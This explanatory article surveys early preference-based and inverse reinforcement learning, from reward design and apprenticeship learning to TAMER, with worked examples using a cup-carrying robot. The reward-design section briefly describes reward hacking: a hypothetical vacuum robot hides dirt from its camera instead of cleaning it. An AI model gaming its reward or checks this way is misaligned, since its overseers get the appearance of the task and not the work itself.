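# Preference-based reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons, 2000 to 2015: early methods and their limits

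## The problem: teaching behaviour without a numerical reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of programs that improve by trial and error. Most reinforcement learning relies on a reward, a number that scores how good each step was. Preference-based methods use comparisons instead, so people don't have to specify that number. A comparison consists of two behaviours shown to a person and the person's answer about which is better. The literature calls this person the expert, even though one aim of the field was to let people with no technical training teach a robot.

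In the early work, from roughly 2000 to 2015, researchers first tried to infer a reward from demonstrations, in which an expert performs the task. From about 2010 they turned to comparisons. They tested their methods mostly on robot tasks and board games. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still justify the field on the grounds that ordinary methods depend on accurately engineered rewards.

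### States, actions and returns

A robot carrying a full cup across a room is at any moment in some state s, which describes the arm's position and speed, the cup's tilt and the amount of liquid left. The robot takes an action a, such as a motor command, and arrives in a next state s′ with probability δ(s′ | s, a). The function δ, called the transition model, is probabilistic because motors slip and liquids slosh. The Markov property is the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. States, actions, transitions and a reward function r(s, a) make up a Markov decision process.

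A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and it usually has adjustable parameters, so that improving the behaviour means changing a list of numbers. Running the policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ).

Running the same policy twice will probably produce different trajectories. A policy π therefore gives each trajectory a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of starting in s₀, of each action under π, and of each transition under δ.

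The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories it might produce.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) point out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that expected return is a drastic compression. It reduces each trajectory to one number, and then reduces the distribution of those numbers to its mean. This makes any two policies comparable, but the comparison is only as good as the reward function r, which someone has to supply.

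### Why the reward is hard to write

Some tasks supply a natural numerical reward. The designer can use passengers' waiting time in elevator control, the distance covered by a robot learning to walk, or the win or loss at the end of a board game. In other tasks, it is obvious which outcomes are better but not what numbers to give them. In robot soccer, an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. The exact numbers matter because a small change in the relative size of two rewards can produce a very different policy. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017), Wirth, Akrour and colleagues trace the difficulty of choosing rewards to four problems.

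One problem with numerical rewards is reward hacking, where the program collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a designer who wants a clean floor might reward a robotic vacuum cleaner when its camera detects no dirt. The robot could then earn the reward by covering the dirt up, which may be less work than cleaning.

A reward that arrives only when the robot reaches its goal defines the task correctly but gives no guidance along the way, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. This is called shaping, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle toward a target, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward again and again. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a condition that prevents this. Leaving discounting aside, the designer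 assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and sets the extra reward for moving from s to s′ to the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The extra rewards around any closed loop then add up to zero, so riding in circles earns no extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is optimal, and that any other form may do so unless the designer knows more about the decision process. The designer must still write the original reward and find a Φ that guides the learner well.

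Designers would also like to forbid some events absolutely. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) simulated a chemotherapy trial with 1,000 virtual patients, six monthly doses of one drug, and a state made up of tumour size and toxicity. In their model, every dose carries some chance that the patient dies. A penalty of minus infinity for death would therefore give every policy an expected return of minus infinity, leaving the learner no basis for preferring a careful treatment to a reckless one. So they chose a finite reward of −60 for a death and a bonus of 15 for a cure. Their stated reason is that overall survival is the main endpoint in most phase III trials, which explains why the penalty is large but not why it is 60, a figure that Fürnkranz and colleagues call rather arbitrary. The choice matters because four cure bonuses now cancel one death in the sum of rewards, and few doctors would want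 to defend that exchange rate or any other.

The chemotherapy reward also shows the remaining problem, which is that the designer may not know how to weigh competing goals. A stronger dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic to the patient. Fürnkranz and colleagues count four threshold values and eight scores in the reward that combines tumour size and toxicity, and add that Zhao and colleagues themselves noticed how strongly these numbers influenced the results. A designer who does not know the right trade-off usually tries some numbers, trains a policy, looks at what it does, and tries others.

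That last procedure already includes a comparison. The designer cannot say what number to assign to a month of toxicity, but can judge which of two outcomes is better. Preference-based methods take this judgement as input and leave the program to work out any numerical values it needs.

Comparisons do not fully solve all four problems. They are best suited to unknown trade-offs. They also help with forbidden events, since a doctor can prefer every trajectory in which the patient survives to every one in which the patient dies, without choosing a numerical penalty for death. They are less reliable against reward hacking. Someone who watches the vacuum cleaner hide the dirt will rank that trajectory lower, but someone who sees only the camera's picture can't detect the hidden dirt any better than the reward function could.

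### Asking instead of scoring

Formally the change is small. Wirth and colleagues keep the states, actions and transitions, drop r, and put in its place ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. It is a probability because people make mistakes. The learner never sees ρ, only a growing list of answers. Most of the methods then go round the same loop:

1. Run the current policy, or several candidate policies, and collect trajectories.
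2. Choose two trajectories and show them to the expert.
3. Record which one the expert prefers.
4. Update the learner so that it agrees with the answers so far.
5. Use the updated learner to improve the policy.
6. Run the improved policy and ask again.

Some methods learn once from a fixed set of trajectories and answers. The others have to choose each question as they go, because simulated runs are much easier to get than human answers. A learner may generate far more trajectories than it shows to anyone, and it can still use the unjudged ones to learn how the robot's world responds to its actions.

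Ordinary reinforcement learning also alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, but each step is evaluated with a number, which an algorithm can pass back to earlier steps. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the evaluation is one bit for two whole trajectories. If the expert prefers one carry of the cup to another, she does not necessarily prefer the first half of one to the first half of the other. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in a preliminary survey also titled *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that such an answer does not hold for parts of a trajectory, because nobody knows what the missing steps contributed. Working out which steps were responsible for the judgement is the credit assignment problem.

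The two trajectories should also start from the same state. If one carry begins with a half-empty cup, the expert may prefer it because the start was easier rather than because the policy was better. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between different starting states.

### What a learner can keep from the answers

Step 4 does not specify what the program updates. The program can learn a policy, a preference relation, or a utility function, and methods in the field differ most in this choice.

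A program that learns a policy directly looks for parameters that make the trajectories the expert preferred more probable than the ones she rejected. A single answer τ₁ ≻ τ₂ requires only that the policy give τ₁ a higher probability than τ₂, which is a very weak condition because a difference of one in a billion would satisfy it. The conditions from many answers may also contradict one another, so each method needs some way to weigh them. The advantage of learning the policy directly is that it avoids errors from an intermediate model.

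Learning a preference relation means training a model to predict the expert's choices. In the version closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, the model takes a state and two actions and outputs which action is better there. When the cup is full to the brim and the arm is moving fast, for example, it should prefer "slow down" to "speed up". The policy then takes the action that is preferred in the most pairwise comparisons. Because a preference relation doesn't assign scores, it can leave some pairs unordered. An expert may decline to rank two treatments if one has lower toxicity and the other leaves a smaller tumour, and Fürnkranz and colleagues built their framework to allow for that. A numerical reward can't leave a pair unordered, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

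A utility function U(τ) is a numerical score that stands in for the expert's judgement. She prefers τ₁ to τ₂ exactly when U(τ₁) > U(τ₂). The program learns this function from her answers instead of relying on a designer's guess. It can then score a new trajectory without asking anyone, and if the score is a sum over steps, standard reinforcement learning can maximise it as a reward. Errors in the utility then become errors in the policy. The approach also assumes that the expert could rank every pair. Wirth and colleagues distinguish "utility" from "reward" because the estimate may shift as answers come in, and because it need not reproduce whatever the expert has in mind as long as it leads to the same best policy.

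Of the fifteen lines of work in the survey's overview, which runs to 2017, eleven learn a utility function, two learn a preference relation and two learn a policy.

### A spill against ten seconds

The example of the robot with the cup can show how much, or how little, we learn from one answer. We describe each trajectory by two measured properties, or features: the time it took, in tens of seconds, and the number of spills. In trajectory A = (2, 1), the robot took 20 seconds and spilled once. In trajectory B = (3, 0), it took 30 seconds and spilled nothing.

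The most common form of utility in the literature multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the expert's weights are −1 for time and −2 for spills. Then

U(A) = (−1)(2) + (−2)(1) = −4,

U(B) = (−1)(3) + (−2)(0) = −3.

B is better by a margin, or difference in utility, of 1. A trajectory's utility can also be computed by adding up its steps. If a step lasts one second, each step subtracts 0.1 and each spill subtracts another 2. The utility therefore serves as a return with γ = 1. Wirth and colleagues report that every approach in their survey that sums utility this way omits the discount, so that the expert doesn't have to consider later steps counting for less.

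The learner receives only the answer "B", not the weights. If t is the penalty for ten seconds and c is the penalty for a spill, B wins when −3t > −2t − c, which simplifies to c > t. The answer therefore shows only that the penalty for a spill is larger than the penalty for ten seconds. The weights (−1, −2) satisfy this condition, but so do (−1, −1.1) and (−1, −50).

Both sets of weights fit the expert's one answer, but they can lead to quite different behaviour. For example, a third carry that takes 50 seconds and spills nothing has a utility of −5 under (−1, −2). That is worse than A's −4, so the robot should accept the spill. Under (−1, −50), the third carry's utility is still −5 but A's drops to −52, so the robot should choose the slower carry.

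Some of this freedom has no effect on behaviour. Doubling both weights to (−2, −4) doubles the margin to 2 but leaves the order of all trajectories unchanged. More generally, multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the optimal policy, a fact Ng and colleagues take from utility theory. Only the ratio of the weights matters for the behaviour, so one can fix the time weight at −1 and ask only about the spill weight. The absolute size of the margin matters later, when a formula relates it to the chance of a wrong answer.

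The two features may also leave out something the expert cares about. She may have chosen B because A passed too close to a laptop. A learner given only time and spills would attribute her choice to the spill, and no number of further answers could teach it about laptops. Most of the early methods required someone to define the features in advance, which, as Wirth and colleagues remark, shifts the problem to the user.

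### The main works, 2000 to 2015

- 2000: Ng and Russell publish algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.
- 2004: Abbeel and Ng define the decision process without a reward and use it to imitate an expert.
- 2008: Ziebart and colleagues allow for demonstrations that fall short of the best behaviour.
- 2010: Zucker and colleagues learn a utility from comparisons of single states and hand it to a planner.
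- 2011: Akrour and colleagues learn a utility from ranked trajectories.
- 2012: Akrour and colleagues choose each new question by its expected usefulness; Wilson and colleagues learn a distribution over policies from comparisons of short snippets; Fürnkranz and colleagues learn to rank the actions in each state.
- 2013: Busa-Fekete and colleagues rank whole policies against one another; Jain and colleagues learn from people who correct a robot arm's movements.
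- 2014: Akrour and colleagues build the expert's mistakes into the learning of the utility.
- 2015: Kupcsik and colleagues teach a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person.

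## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and where demonstrations fail

An expert might demonstrate the cup task by steering the robot arm across the room while the program records the trajectory. The program can then copy her actions or try to infer the reward that explains them.

Copying is ordinary supervised learning. The program fits a function that predicts the action from the state, using pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations. Argall and colleagues surveyed methods of this kind in 2009 under the name learning from demonstration. Copying works as long as new situations resemble the demonstrated ones. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a robot arm that learned to follow a demonstrated path by being penalized for straying from it. That suits a task where the goal is to repeat the path, but it would fail on a highway,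 where the pattern of traffic is different every time.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. A robot whose reward specifies how much worse a spill is than a delay can plan a route around a chair that wasn't there during the demonstration. But many different rewards explain the same behaviour, which makes the inference difficult.

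### Which rewards explain a policy

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts for a general audience, starts with the easiest case, in which the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy are known. Here a₁ denotes the expert's action in each state, R is the list of rewards, one per state, and P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a.

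The condition that R must meet follows in a few lines, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students. The value V of a state is the expected return from there under the expert's policy. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of the next one, so V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when a₁ leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Substituting for V gives

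(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a, in every state.

Suppose the robot can be in only two places, the counter and the table. From either place, one action takes it to the table and the other to the counter, and the expert always goes to the table. The condition then reduces to R(table) ≥ R(counter). Rewards of 0 for the counter and 1 for the table satisfy it, and so do −5 and 3.

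Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition, as all-zero rewards do in every decision process, because any matrix times a list of zeros is a list of zeros. If nothing earns a reward, all policies have the same return, so the expert's policy is as good as any other. Martin points out in a lecture that the same holds for any constant reward.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling the rewards or adding Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping terms doesn't change the best policy. Other differences between possible rewards matter once the robot faces a new situation, and better data from the same setting doesn't remove them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward. They show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify it if the demonstrator is also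 assumed to favour randomness in its policy.

Ng and Russell had to choose among the candidates some other way. They looked for the reward that separates the expert's action most clearly from the next best one, and preferred rewards that are zero in most states. This becomes a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly:

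maximise Σₛ min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max. Without the bound R_max, the program could widen the gap forever by multiplying the rewards. The number λ sets the price of a non-zero reward.

For the robot with two places, the gap is R(table) − R(counter) in each state, so the objective is 2[R(table) − R(counter)] − λ[|R(table)| + |R(counter)|]. With R_max = 1 and λ below 2, the solution is R(table) = 1 and R(counter) = −1. With λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the solution is again the all-zero reward. The solution therefore depends on λ, which someone has to tune, and the expert's behaviour does not imply that her real reward is sparse or that it favours her actions by a wide margin.

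Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, add two practical objections. The linear programme needs a good estimate of the optimal policy in every state, which is hard to get if the expert rarely visits some of them. In some decision processes, every action also has an equally good alternative, so there is no gap to maximise. Ng and Russell also gave a version for sampled trajectories. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and repeatedly compares the expert with policies the program has generated. A course at Brown University (2024) describes their algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

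### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng kept the weighted sum of features and gave up on finding the true reward. They asked only for a policy that does about as well as the expert under whatever her reward is. They assume that R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists k features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w lists their unknown weights. The expected return of a policy is then

E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

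The vector μ(π) contains the expected discounted total of each feature. It doesn't depend on the weights, so the program can estimate the expert's totals μ_E by averaging over her demonstrations without knowing what she values. If a learned policy π̃ has totals within a distance ε of hers, then

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for any weights whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1. The two policies earn nearly the same return under every reward of this form, including the expert's. To find such a policy, the program runs a loop:

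1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise solve the decision process with those weights as the reward, which gives a new policy.
5. Compute the new policy's totals, add it to the list and return to step 2.

For the robot with the cup, the two features could be whether the arm is moving fast and whether the cup is level. With γ = 0.9, a feature that is present at every step has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the expert's totals are (4, 9) and the random policy's are (1, 5), the difference is (3, 4). The unit-length weights that give the largest margin point in the same direction as this difference, so w = (0.6, 0.8) and the margin is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

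The program now solves the decision process for that reward. Suppose it finds a policy with totals (10, 5), which always moves fast and keeps the cup level about half the time. Its return under w is 10, against 9.6 for the expert, so this reward puts too much weight on speed. In the next round, the weights must give the expert a higher return than both policies. She is faster than one and slower than the other, but her total for keeping the cup level is 4 higher than either of theirs, so the best choice is w = (0, 1), with a margin of 4.

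If the best policy under the new weights has totals (3, 10), the program can stop. A mixture of the three policies now matches the expert's totals of (4, 9) exactly on average, so no weights put her ahead of all three. To follow the mixture, the robot picks one policy at the start of each run, choosing the careful one 80% of the time, the racing one about 16% and the random one about 4%.

The example also shows a weakness in the guarantee. The robot's expected return matches the expert's, but in about one run in six it races across the room, which is very unlike how she carries a cup. As an alternative to mixing, Abbeel and Ng suggest letting the designer look at the policies on the list and pick an acceptable one.

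They prove that the loop ends after on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds, and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. By this formula, coming within 1 of the expert's return with 95% confidence would take about 1,750 demonstrations for the two cup features. This is a worst-case bound, and the experiments needed far fewer. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows only in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

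In their first experiment, a simulated agent moved on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The grid was divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. The method came close to the expert's performance with a handful of demonstrations. Of three methods that copied the expert's actions, one needed far more demonstrations, and the other two never reached that level because their policies could only choose one pattern of actions per region. The comparison somewhat favours inverse reinforcement learning because the features were the 64 regions, which exactly matched the structure of the hidden reward. The expert was also a program that acted optimally.

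The second experiment used a highway simulator. The learner's car drove at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other cars, and could choose among three lanes and the strips of ground on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, the program ran 30 rounds, and a person looked at the resulting policies and chose one. The table shows how often the car collided and how much of the drive it spent in the right lane.

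| Demonstrated style | Collisions: expert / learned | Right lane: expert / learned | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | 59.8% / 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 70.6% / 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29.1% / 26.7% | +0.108 |
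| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | +0.009 |

The weights make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. They are negative for the drivers who avoid collisions, positive for those who seek them, and close to zero for the one who doesn't care. Two minutes of driving per style is impressively little. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence is the match in totals and the authors' judgement that the styles look alike. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) later applied the idea to a robotic car in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, inferring the trade-offs between driving costs from a few demonstrations.

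### Experts who make mistakes

Ng and Russell's condition treats every demonstrated action as optimal. A real driver sometimes brakes late or misses an exit, and then there may be no interesting reward that satisfies the condition. Two later methods replace the condition with probabilities, which also provides a way to choose among rewards.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior, a probability for each possible reward before anyone has seen a demonstration. As Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis write it, the probability of a reward R after a demonstration D is

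P(R | D) ∝ exp[η Σₜ Q*_R(sₜ, aₜ)] × P(R).

Here Q*_R(s, a) is the best expected return available after taking action a in state s if R is the reward, and η measures how reliable the expert is. The result is a posterior distribution over rewards, in which several rewards remain plausible when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis consider the exponential term an ad hoc choice and probably the method's weakest point. One can see a problem in the formula as written. Adding a constant to the reward in every state raises every Q, and so raises the exponential term, even though it explains the expert's choices no better. They model the expert's policy explicitly instead, with the softmax rule

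π(a | s) = exp[η Q*_R(s, a)] / Σ_b exp[η Q*_R(s, b)],

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. A constant now cancels out. With η = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time. With η = 5, she takes it more than 99% of the time.

This handles the all-zero reward without a rule that excludes it. Under that reward, the expert is equally likely to take either action, so each observed choice has a probability of 0.5. Under a reward that values her chosen action 1 higher than the alternative, each choice has a probability of 0.73. If the two rewards start out equally probable, the second is about 45 times as probable after ten such choices. One mistake by the expert would then roughly halve this ratio, whereas under Ng and Russell's condition it would rule out the second reward.

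Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole trajectories. If actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

P(τ | θ) = exp[θ·f(τ)] / Z(θ),

where f(τ) adds up the features along the trajectory, θ contains their weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp[θ·f] over all possible trajectories. Lecturers at Brown University summarise the assumption as high-reward trajectories being exponentially more likely, and ask their students whether that is reasonable. In the earlier cup example, carry A had a utility of −4 and carry B of −3, so an expert of this kind would produce B about 2.7 times as often as A.

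The method's name comes from how it chooses among the many policies and mixtures that can match the expert's feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one that still matches, to add as few assumptions as possible beyond the totals. They fit θ by following the difference between the expert's average totals and the model's expected totals. When the two agree, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The group tried the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who are skilled but don't take the best route every time.

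### What demonstrations leave out

All of these methods need someone who can do the task, which is a serious restriction. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated runner. Anyone can see whether it is running properly, but almost nobody could work out the right commands for all its joints. A comparison requires only that the expert recognise better behaviour, so she can teach tasks she can't perform, and even people who can't operate the robot can teach it.

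Two other complaints about demonstrations are weaker reasons to prefer comparisons. One is that someone has to supply the features, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledge. A separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward, but it would make k enormous and greatly increase the number of demonstrations their bound requires. Most early comparison methods also needed hand-made features.

The other complaint is that learning a reward from demonstrations takes too much computation. Abbeel and Ng solve a decision process in every round, so the driving experiment required 30 solutions per style. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drew 10,000 sample rewards to approximate their posterior, and each sample needed its own solution. This is feasible for a small grid but not for a robot with many joints. But a program that learns a utility from comparisons also has to find a policy that maximises it, so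 switching to comparisons reduces the computation only if the program can work with fewer or rougher solutions.

Comparisons do change which behaviour the expert judges. In a demonstration, she shows one trajectory and implicitly prefers it to everything else she could have done. In the earlier example, carry A spills, B is slower but doesn't spill, and the 50-second carry, here called C, doesn't spill either. The expert will demonstrate B whether her weights for time and spills are (−1, −2) or (−1, −50). If somebody then blocks the route that makes B possible, the robot has to choose between A and C, and the right choice depends on her weights. A single comparison of A with C would distinguish the two sets of weights, which no number of perfect demonstrations in the original room could do.

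An imperfect expert reveals a little more. The maximum entropy formula predicts that she mistakenly produces A more often than C if the weights are (−1, −2), and almost never produces A if they are (−1, −50). The learner could tell these weights apart with enough demonstrations, but it would have to wait for her to make informative mistakes instead of asking her.

Wirth and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the expert's demonstrations, because all its trajectories come from the expert and it gets no new feedback. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had already reported a result that contradicts the broad form of this claim. They tested their softmax method on randomly generated decision processes and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. The simulated demonstrator followed the softmax rule, so it sometimes chose actions that were worse under its own reward. The program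 inferred this reward and computed the best policy for the reward it had inferred. Their basic sampling method consistently beat the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal.

Three older methods in the same test did not improve on the demonstrator on average: Ng and Russell's linear programme, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire that could in principle have done so. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give a theoretical reason to expect the same of maximum entropy methods, which keep the learned policy close to the demonstrator's and so make it almost certain to perform neither much worse nor much better.

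So a program can do better than its teacher if it can separate her intentions from her errors. This was possible in these experiments because the demonstrator's errors were random and came from the same softmax formula that the learner assumed. The transition probabilities were also known. But people's errors are often systematic. An expert who steers a robot arm with a joystick may move it slowly every time because she can't control it at speed. A learner using the softmax model would infer that she prefers slow movement, and more demonstrations would only strengthen that inference. If the robot could show her a fast movement that spills nothing next to her own slow one, she could correct the mistake by saying once which she prefers.

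Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment already relied on a person's judgement of the learner's own behaviour, since somebody looked through the policies and picked one. That judgement came after learning had ended, so the program could not use it to improve. The program could use comparisons made during learning, but each provides much less information than a demonstration. Two minutes of demonstrated driving supplied 1,200 recorded states, whereas a comparison supplies a single bit. A learner that uses comparisons instead of demonstrations therefore has to be much more careful about which behaviours it shows the expert.

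## Choosing what to ask the expert

A program can ask an expert to compare trajectories, give the right action in a given state, state the size of a reward, or give a mark out of ten. *Direct Value Learning* (Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag, 2014) describes the field's general trend as a move from rewards to preferences over trajectories, which "allegedly" require less expertise from the teacher. The caution is fair, because most early methods took their answers from a program rather than a person.

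### The right action in a chosen state

In an ordinary demonstration, the expert decides which states the program gets to see. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program decide. It picks a state and asks her what she would do there. The method is a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the softmax rule for the expert's choices, and it repeats four steps:

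1. Draw sample rewards from the posterior, given the actions seen so far.
2. Find the policy that goes with each sampled reward.
3. Measure in every state how much these policies disagree.
4. Ask for the action in the state with the most disagreement.

To measure disagreement, the program divides the probabilities from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals. For a state s and an action a, μ_sa(k) is the share of the sampled policies that take a with a probability in interval k. The disagreement in s is the entropy, averaged over the available actions A:

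H(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log μ_sa(k).

This is zero if all the policies fall into the same interval for every action. If half of them always go left and the other half always go right, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The program looks for disagreement between policies because some uncertainty about the reward has no effect on behaviour. In a corridor where the robot can only move forward, every reward leads to the same action, so asking the expert about it would not change what the robot does.

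In one simulated test, the program had to find the peak of a curve along 21 positions from −1 to 1. Six demonstrated actions near the ends showed only that the peak lay between −0.8 and 0.8. The program then queried the expert at positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and learned the right policy for the true peak at 0.15. This is close to a binary search, which halves the remaining range with each question. Melo and Lopes later developed that idea into a separate method in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

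Lopes and colleagues' method needed about a third as many answers as a program that asked about random cells on a grid of 225 cells where only the goal's location was unknown. It had no clear advantage on a grid of 100 cells, each with its own unknown reward. The choice of question hardly matters in that case because an answer about one cell reveals little about the others. Choosing questions carefully helps when the rewards of different states are linked, for example by shared features.

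Each answer is informative, but the expert has to know the right action in whatever state the program picks. For the robot arm, this could mean choosing a command for every joint while the cup is already tipping over. Anyone who can't demonstrate the task will struggle to answer such questions too.

### Bounds on a reward

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, ask the expert a yes-or-no question about the reward itself: is the reward for action a in state s at least b? The expert doesn't have to think in numbers, because the program can turn the question into a gamble. Suppose a spill is worth 0 and a quick, clean step is worth 1. To find out whether a slow step is worth at least 0.6, the program offers her a choice between a slow step for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the quick step and a 40% chance of a spill. If she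 takes the slow step, its value is at least 0.6.

The program also has to choose a sensible policy when the expert's answers don't fully determine the reward. Regan and Boutilier define the regret of a policy under a reward r as the return it loses compared with the best policy for r. A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret under any reward consistent with the answers. The program picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

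Suppose the robot can only choose between carry A, which takes 20 seconds and spills once, and carry C, which takes 50 seconds and spills nothing. Every ten seconds adds a penalty of 1, and a spill adds a penalty c, which is between 1 and 50. A's total penalty could exceed C's by as much as 47, if c is 50. C's could exceed A's by at most 2, if c is 1, so the program starts with C.

If the expert's real penalty c is 2 and every question tests the midpoint of the remaining range, the program needs five questions to establish that c is below 3, which makes A the better carry. Asking the expert to choose between A and C would have settled this in one question. However, the midpoint questions also narrow down c for other decisions.

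Regan and Boutilier tested two ways of choosing the next question on random decision processes with 50 unknown rewards. One asks about the reward with the widest remaining range. The other also takes into account how often the current policy, or its worst-case rival, would collect that reward. With the second method, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. Yet 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, against 15.6% with the first method, so a program can find an optimal policy without learning the rewards precisely. The expert in these tests was simulated and answered from the true reward without mistakes.

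Regan and Boutilier also point out, but do not solve, the problem that real experts confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. For example, someone may call the doorway a good place for the robot because it leads to the table, although standing in a doorway achieves nothing. They suggest that comparing trajectories would keep reward and value separate. Because a full trajectory may contain irrelevant detail, they would summarise it by counting the events that matter, much as the cup example counts spills.

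### Approval and disapproval: TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system that needs no questions at all. In TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, a person watches the program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's response to action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. In the experiments, the model was a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s, a). After a response h, the program corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

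w ← w + α [h − w·φ(s, a)] φ(s, a),

where α sets the size of the correction. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay as they are, since she may have looked away or be satisfied.

TAMER considers only the trainer's next response, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would add up all the approval the program expects in future. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer considers where an action leads before responding, so her response directly labels the action as good or bad. This leaves most of the credit assignment to the trainer rather than the program.

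Because people take time to react, some uncertainty remains about which step a trainer's response refers to. In fast tasks, TAMER spreads each response over the last few steps, according to how likely each is to be the one the trainer meant. In the game Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to get up a hill, a step lasted about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a reaction time anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A key press at the very end of a step gives that step no credit, the one before it 25%, and the two before that 37.5% each.

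Nine people used TAMER to train a program to play Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a piece. According to the instructions that Knox and Stone published, practice took about 10 minutes and the real session about 15. By its third game, the program cleared 65.89 lines on average, while the next best method at that stage cleared 5. Methods that learned without a person did far better in the end. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines, but it took 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most TAMER trainers stopped after about five games because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

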